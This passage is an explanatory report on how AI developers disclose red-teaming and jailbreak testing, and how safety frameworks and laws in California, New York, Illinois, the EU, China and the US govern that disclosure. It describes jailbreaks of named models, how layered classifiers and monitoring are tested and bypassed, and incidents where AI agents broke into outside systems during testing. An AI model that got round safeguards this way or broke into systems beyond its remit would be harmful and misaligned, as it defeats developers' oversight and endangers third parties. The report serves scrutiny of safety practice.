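# How much AI companies disclose about red-teaming and jailbreak testing

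## What is published, and what do red-teaming and jailbreaks mean?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they manage severe risks and what their safety tests found. These documents can cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, including who attacked it, for how long, with what access, and how often they succeeded. Companies differ greatly in how much of this they disclose, mostly in the reports that accompany individual models. Their standing policies are more alike because they contain promises to test, while the results appear elsewhere.

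### The kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's standing document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. In it, Anthropic sets thresholds of dangerous capability, such as significantly helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and commits to testing its models against them and publishing the findings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, while three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have published none.

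Companies publish a model report with a particular model and call it a system card, a model card or a safety report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September runs to more than 200 pages and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model under two levels of protection. Anyone may use Fable, while Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the newest version, which it presented on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Judging by the walk-through in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November card also keeps the main chapters in the same order, so a reader can follow one company's cards from release to release, although different companies don't share a common order.

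A periodic risk report covers all of a company's models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the company's models and conduct as of 15 July. It is 186 pages long, and a new edition appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic discusses its protections in depth in the risk report and uses the system card to record what a new model changes, so anyone checking the safeguards on Fable 5.1 has to read both.

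"Transparency report" is a legal term for the disclosure that California's SB 53 requires for each model. Companies usually meet this requirement by publishing the model report, so a reader looking for Anthropic's disclosure on Fable 5.1 would turn to the September card.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019. The cards were to be short documents explaining what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising the system card, which widened the subject from the model to the whole product around it. The label is now a poor guide to what a document contains. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards and Google publishes model cards, all on the testing of their leading models, while many of Meta's 22 system cards explain how Facebook and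 Instagram rank what people see.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models and found large differences in scope, depth and structure. OpenAI's documents gave the most space to safety tests, including red-teaming by several outside organisations, while Meta's focused on its environmental footprint, among other things. The paper also scored 50 models for completeness, and xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were near the top with about 80%. That score is a poor guide to disclosure about attacks, because red-teaming results count for only one point in a hundred and jailbreaks for four.

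### Red-teaming and jailbreaks

Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The word comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. Model reports use it for two different exercises. For the "expert red teaming" on biological weapons in the September card, Anthropic mostly gave specialists a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, so they had no safeguards to defeat. It asked them to grade how much the model's advice would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the red-teaming of Fable 5.1's cyber protections, Anthropic hired firms to try to get past them, and only this kind of exercise yields evidence about jailbreaks.

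A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and the developer decides what they should refuse. Fable 5.1 will search source code for security flaws for anyone who asks, while Fable 5 blocked such requests more often, so the same answer might count as a jailbreak of one model and ordinary service from the other. This leads to disputes. Soon after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. When the testing firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests in all of them, although four of the sessions had ended in a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing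 these details, but it was judging whether a model it sells had failed.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests in a domain. It is more dangerous than a narrow one because a serious attack takes many steps, and the same method may work for all of them. Testers set their own cut-offs for "many". Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes breadth as one of four scores, and a method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. The other three scores measure how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one before. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it.

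A jailbreak's severity depends on the date as well as the model. In one of the company's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. That would have been a severe break in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. In the September card, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of the scale, so the company may know of any number of less severe ones.

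A single jailbreak can have large consequences. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 off the market within days of its launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique prompted the order, and that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

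### One request, several layers

Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop a model from giving users harmful help. For example, Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers should always block requests to write ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files for extortion.

The company can first try to stop the request by controlling who has access. It can limit its most permissive model to verified customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and close the accounts of people it has caught before. To test this layer, someone would apply under a false identity or try to return after a ban. This would measure how well the company identifies its customers, but not how well its safeguards handle prompts.

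The input classifier comes next. It is a separate model that screens what the user types. Real systems do not always separate input screening from output screening. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic runs a probe across all traffic. The probe reads the main model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it works. Anything that looks cyber-related goes to a second model, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block. When something is blocked, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable on most interfaces.

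A simple way to test a classifier is to run it on labelled examples and count how many harmful ones it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of Anthropic's test of this kind. But the examples are fixed, so the test doesn't show how a classifier handles a real attacker, who rewords the request after every block. Mistaken blocks matter too, because a company can catch more harmful requests by also blocking more harmless ones, which annoys customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the original Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions.

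If the request for ransomware reaches the main model, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. To measure this layer alone, testers switch off the others. Anthropic left out the classifiers and the later monitoring when it tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in seven languages. It reported that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them through the programming interface and to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where standing instructions from the company accompany each conversation. Because the other layers were off, these figures don't measure how often the finished product withstands misuse. They also don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, since the tests used single requests without an attacker who tries again.

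An output classifier checks a model's answer as it is written and can cut it off. To test the classifier separately from the model's refusals, testers run it on the output of a helpful-only model, which reliably answers harmful requests, and count how many harmful answers the classifier misses. If they use the main model instead, a good result may only mean that the model refused the requests.

Monitoring comes last, hours or days after the conversation, when staff and automated tools search past traffic for patterns of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, from scams to biological misuse. Such cases show that monitoring catches some misuse. To measure what share it catches, and how fast, a tester would have to plant known misuse in the traffic and record what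 is detected and when.

The results of all these tests hold only if the layer is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors, and even an excellent red team attacking the public product would not have noticed. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August risk report, and The Next Web's article on the report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, led with it.

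### Why capability results say nothing about safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do without safeguards. In one such test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 is the same model with safeguards on. When the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against it with 24 pieces of vulnerable code, the attacker obtained no working exploit. The tasks were different, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards. But a reader who had only the Firefox figure would know how much damage a successful jailbreak could do, but not how hard one was to find.

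Refusals can make a capability test inaccurate, because a model that declines a task looks less capable than it is. Switching off the classifiers does not fix this, because the model itself is still trained to refuse. Anthropic therefore used an earlier helpful-only version for much of its biological testing.

Model reports often give more space to capability tests than to attacks on safeguards. The September card has about six pages of cyber capability tests and about four on attacks against the cyber safeguards. On chemical and biological weapons, it has about sixteen pages of capability evidence and no section on attacks against the biological classifiers. This is partly because the frameworks' thresholds mostly concern capability, so a company has to show whether a model crosses one before it decides what protection to add. Capability benchmarks are also easier to publish. Their tasks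 stay fixed, so anyone can compare two models on them, whereas a successful jailbreak goes out of date once the company blocks it. A precise account of a jailbreak would also help the next attacker. That risk justifies withholding the method, but not the number of hours the testers worked or how often they succeeded.

### Six things to look for

Readers can compare companies' disclosures when each one includes the six facts in the table. The thin entries are invented examples. The full entries come from what Anthropic published about Fable 5.1, unless they name another source.

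| Reporting item | Thin disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards described | "The model has strong protections against misuse." | A probe screens all traffic, a second model helps decide what to block, and a weaker model answers blocked requests. |
| Attackers and their access | "Outside experts tested the model." | An automated attacker had up to 400 calls to the model, learned of each block, and could go back and try again. |
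| Effort | "Testing was extensive." | Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. |
| Definition of success | "We found no serious jailbreaks." | An automatic check confirmed whether the attack had reached its goal on a sealed-off test machine. |
| Results | "The safeguards performed well." | Gray Swan's attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 queries, both of them dual-use, meaning fit for defence as well as attack. |
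| Failures with fixes | "We fixed the issues that testers found." | A new classifier blocks the technique behind Fable 5's withdrawal in over 99% of cases (Poireault). |

The items need to be read together. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the safeguards failed. It is hard to interpret without knowing who was attacking and what counted as a success. Even the fuller entries have gaps. Anthropic gives the number of hours Trajectory Labs worked but not the number of people who did the work. For another firm, 10a Labs, it reports over 6,700 prompts but doesn't give the hours.

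## What does the law require companies to publish?

None of the main AI laws requires a company to publish how often attackers got past its model's safeguards. California makes the largest developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. European rules call for much more detail on adversarial testing (red-teaming), but companies send most of it to a regulator. Chinese companies file their security assessments with the state, and the US government has declined to release the details of its own testing scheme.

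### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires any developer that has trained a large enough model to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and add four summaries to each transparency report.

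The report required by California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* must cover the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and whatever else the company did to follow the framework. The company must publish the report by the time it releases the model.

Neither "red-teaming" nor "jailbreak" appears in the act. It addresses attacks on safeguards only through the framework, in which a company must describe its approach to certain subjects, including the use of third parties to assess whether its protections work. The company must then do what its framework says, so a promise to red-team every model becomes a legal duty. But a company can limit its duties by promising little, because the act sets no particular standards for these frameworks. An analysis for the California State Assembly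 noted the same about an earlier draft. Companies can also rewrite their promises, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A report with very little detail could therefore comply. For example, a company could write that it had assessed its model for biological risk, found the risk acceptable with safeguards in place, and involved two outside firms. That would arguably cover the first three summaries without showing how hard the firms had tried to get past the safeguards or whether they had succeeded.

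The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A hack in which a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step seems to fall outside all three. If so, much of what Anthropic published about attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards went beyond what California requires.

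Companies may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't require them to show that text to a regulator. The redaction rules apply only to material that a company removes from a document, so a company that never included its attack success rate in the summary doesn't have to explain the omission.

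The act is stricter about false statements than about omissions. A developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Falsely claiming that testers had found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons could be illegal, while leaving the subject out would usually be legal. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

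*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. For jailbreak testing, the law has so far relied much more on trust than on verification. It doesn't assign any official to check transparency reports. Companies don't have to report successful jailbreaks to the state as incidents unless the jailbreaks lead to something much worse, and the incident reports that the state does receive are exempt from public records requests.

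### Which models the California law covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted operations the way the statute does, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports on most of the models it released that year.

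The statute's count includes the computing used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If it later trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered. The count would restart at zero for a successor trained from scratch, however capable it was. The act also doesn't specify whether to count the computing that other models use to generate training data.

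A company that has trained even one model above the computing threshold remains a "frontier developer", but it must publish transparency reports only for the models that exceed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell which ones do. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high, so a watchdog relying on them might wrongly accuse Anthropic of failing to publish a required report. Anthropic publishes system cards for its leading models anyway, but a company that wanted to stop could potentially do so legally.

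The threshold was meant to identify the most capable models, but it does this less well as training becomes more efficient. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms rather than extra computing. The act partly anticipates this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can change. In making its recommendation, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

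### Alleged breaches so far

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, although a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with this rating, against dangers such as the model deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI's tests suggested it could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the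 model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

A dispute about jailbreaks could easily go the same way, though this one was about something else. When the law enforces a company's own promises, vague wording gives the company a defence. A commitment to "robust" red-teaming would be very hard to enforce, unlike a commitment to a set number of hours by testers with a specified level of access.

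The second accusation more directly concerns the duty to publish. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI in November, over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition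 and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can be based on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still come into the case. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that the spokesperson said every major lab has identified.

The complaint also alleges that the state learned little from its subpoenas. Bonta's office says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, a state with the legal power to demand documents struggled to learn more than the company had already published, and ordinary readers don't have that power.

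### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law "closely tracks" California's in many respects, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. California has no equivalent. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to issue regulations from SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's regulator might therefore be able to ask for specific facts about red-teaming and jailbreak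 testing without a new law, if it chose to.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from audits. All three require companies to publish a framework and transparency reports and to send officials risk assessments and incident reports, but none requires companies to publish an attack success rate.

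From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the act sets detailed requirements for the auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

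The audits should make it harder for a company to claim testing that never took place. They are less likely to show whether the safeguards work well, because a compliance auditor checks a company against its obligations. If the framework requires outside red-teaming before each release, the auditor can confirm that it happened, but has nothing to compare the results with unless the framework also sets an acceptable level of resistance to jailbreaks.

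### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered in Europe but not in California. The act gave the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

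Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Measure 3.2 of that chapter calls for state-of-the-art model evaluations and lists red-teaming as one possible method. Under Appendix 3, companies have to test how well their safeguards hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks, and to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Under Measure 3.5, companies should give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including access to a version with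 as few safeguards as possible.

The company writes all this up in a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The table compares these duties with California's, using the six reporting items.

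| Reporting item | SB 53, published | EU code, sent to the AI Office | EU code, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards described | General approach in the framework | All safety measures and their limitations | High-level description |
| Attackers and their access | Extent of third-party involvement | Access given to internal and outside testers | Not specified |
| Effort | Not specified | Resources given to testers | Not specified |
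| Definition of success | Not specified | How each evaluation was scored | Not specified |
| Results | Summary | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | High-level description |
| Failures with fixes | Not specified | Partly, through the limitations of safeguards | Not specified |

The AI Office should therefore be able to judge a company's red-teaming far better than the public can. But even the code doesn't set a standard measure. One company could report the share of attacks that succeeded, another could report the number of hours before the first jailbreak, and both could comply. The AI Office would then have no simple way to tell which model was harder to break, even with detailed reports from both companies.

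### China and the US federal government

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion. Providers must also register their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services it has registered but not the assessments. So DeepSeek may have given unpublished test results to the Chinese state, even though it has published no safety framework.

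China's official guidance also comes closest to setting a numerical standard for safeguards. In 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Using both figures is sensible, since a model could pass the first test by refusing everything. But the tests use prepared questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. They don't measure whether an attacker could get an answer by repeatedly rewording a question.

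In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice. The evidence includes the Commerce Department's June order that used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

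The Fable 5 order is the clearest case so far of a government acting on a jailbreak, and it did not depend on any of the disclosure laws. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government may well be testing safeguards thoroughly before release, but outsiders can't tell whether its testers try to jailbreak the models at all, or what result would lead them to object.

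## What do the safety frameworks promise?

California can hold a company to what it writes in its safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both commit in theirs to testing whether their safeguards work, but neither names a result that the safeguards must achieve, so company leaders decide whether they are good enough. Outside review is mostly optional, and neither company commits to publishing an attack success rate. In 2025, xAI did set a numerical limit on how often its model may answer forbidden questions.

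### Which versions are current

Four of the five main US developers revised their frameworks in 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions commitment by commitment. The table shows the latest major revision of each framework. "Moved" means a commitment now appears only in another document or in a section of non-binding recommendations.

| Developer | Current version | Revision compared | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Company's account of the changes |
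|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Narrative |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Itemised list |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 2026 | 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Itemised list |
| Meta | 2, 2026 | 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Itemised list |
| xAI | June 2026 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None |

The counts are approximate. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The counts also give every commitment equal weight, so dropping a duty to red-team counts the same as loosening a minor procedure. The overall direction is still clear, since three quarters of the changes to existing commitments across the seven companies weakened, removed or moved them. Where companies published an account of a revision, they clearly identified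 only about a third of the changes.

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its framework as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI has been working on a replacement for its own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began preparing it after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) also links the rewrite to Astra, an upcoming model that was close to the framework's top level of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that the model had reached that level, still linked to the framework of April 2025.

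Both companies have a second framework for legal compliance. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and calls the RSP voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but none of the RSP's four capability thresholds does, so the RSP alone gives an incomplete picture of Anthropic's commitments. Zhu found that Anthropic had issued four versions of the compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026 and had withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the company's list of changes against the old texts. OpenAI (2026) published its counterpart, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May.

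SB 53 most clearly binds a company to the document it publishes to comply with the act, so a promise that appears only in the company's voluntary policy may be much harder to enforce.

Zhu's September collection covers the twelve developers that had published a framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral are not among them. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have sent the AI Office a framework that the public hasn't seen.

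### When companies must test their safeguards

Anthropic promises to red-team its safeguards continually, but the promise is vague. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve its protections against people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The policy lists red-teaming and bug bounties among these protections, as ways of "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". It doesn't set a schedule, a minimum number of hours or a test that a model must pass before release.

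Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy required any generally available system under the ASL-3 standard, a set of stronger protections for models with certain dangerous capabilities, to pass "intensive red-teaming". Since then, it has contained only the broader promise to keep protections at least as strong as they were. A company could keep that promise and still test a new model less thoroughly than the last one.

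According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests for dangerous capabilities on every model its framework covers before deploying it. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decides what to do next. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group recommends safeguards and an assessment of them. It can also ask for expert red-teaming or an outside assessment to check the capability results, but it doesn't have to.

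In Astra's case, the framework gave OpenAI a reason to test more but let the company decide how much more. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. When early tests couldn't rule this out for Astra, OpenAI said it had scaled up its testing of how well the safeguards withstood attack.

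### What result is good enough

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument" that using or stealing a developer's models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, the argument should cover even well-funded teams.

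These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on known weapons but doesn't guarantee it, partly because attackers keep adapting. It accepts a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors with such a model, it must make the strong argument or delay. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make the strong argument, it must match their overall protection or delay until it does. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about other companies to tell whether either situation applies.

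Anthropic's earlier commitment was much firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise because it thought a pause by one careful company could let the least careful ones set the pace of AI development.

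Anthropic does set itself one minimum, which is that its classifiers must be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it introduced against chemical and biological misuse. In principle, anyone with access to both the old and new classifiers could test this by running the same attacks against them. But the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to making or publishing such a comparison.

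OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for meeting it. In the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI promises to confirm internally and show externally that its safeguards are sufficient. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the company doesn't discuss what level of assurance would be enough. The objection is fair, because two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

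Google DeepMind and Meta also relied on judgement in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. DeepMind's version 3.0 called for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release of a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. Under version 1.1 of its framework, Meta could not release a model that reached the "high" risk level until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate".

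xAI's framework of August 2025 was more specific. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which matches the 95% refusal rate in China's official guidance. Like the Chinese figure, it is easy to check but doesn't measure resistance to a persistent attacker. xAI has revised its framework twice since then without publishing an account of the changes, so readers shouldn't assume that the figure still applies.

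### Who outside the company checks

Anthropic has the most detailed plan for outside review, but requires a review only in narrow circumstances. At least one external reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

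Anthropic's statements in November made it unclear whether the first condition now applies. On 9 November, it published a system card saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But the duty to find a reviewer depends on whether the risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic maintains that none of its models does, it could heavily redact its next report without finding one.

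A full review would be valuable because the reviewer could tell the public whether the hidden evidence on jailbreaks supports Anthropic's conclusions. The reviewer would see almost everything, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and would publish an opinion on the report's reasoning and on whether the public redactions were reasonable. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on work from companies like it. However, they would be reviewing a report, and the policy doesn't give them access to the model to attack it themselves.

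Anthropic also commits to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", such as whether the safeguards worked.

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". According to Zhu, the second version contains only a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this change. Other companies have made similar omissions. Across the revisions that companies described publicly, Zhu found 17 changes to commitments on third-party involvement. The descriptions did not clearly identify about 10 of them.

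### What companies will publish

Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. For each model it covers, the report must describe the safeguards "along with discussion of their effectiveness". Either a detailed table of attack success rates or a few paragraphs of reassurance would meet that requirement. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy refers to system cards but doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing one for every model.

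The 2026 revisions strengthened some of these commitments and weakened others. Version 3.0 introduced the regular risk reports, which must also cover noteworthy changes or lapses in safeguards, such as the contractor traffic that Anthropic left unfiltered. Since July, Anthropic has had to acknowledge each redaction in the public version, and it aims to give a brief reason. The same revision requires Anthropic to share the completely unredacted report with at least 200 employees, where previously it had to share it with all staff with regular clearance. That matters because Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

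The second version of OpenAI's framework introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and assess how well they work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company planned to publish them with each new model, alongside its reports on capabilities. This schedule is more useful than Anthropic's to a reader interested in jailbreaks, because the evidence on safeguards would be published when the model is released.

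### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

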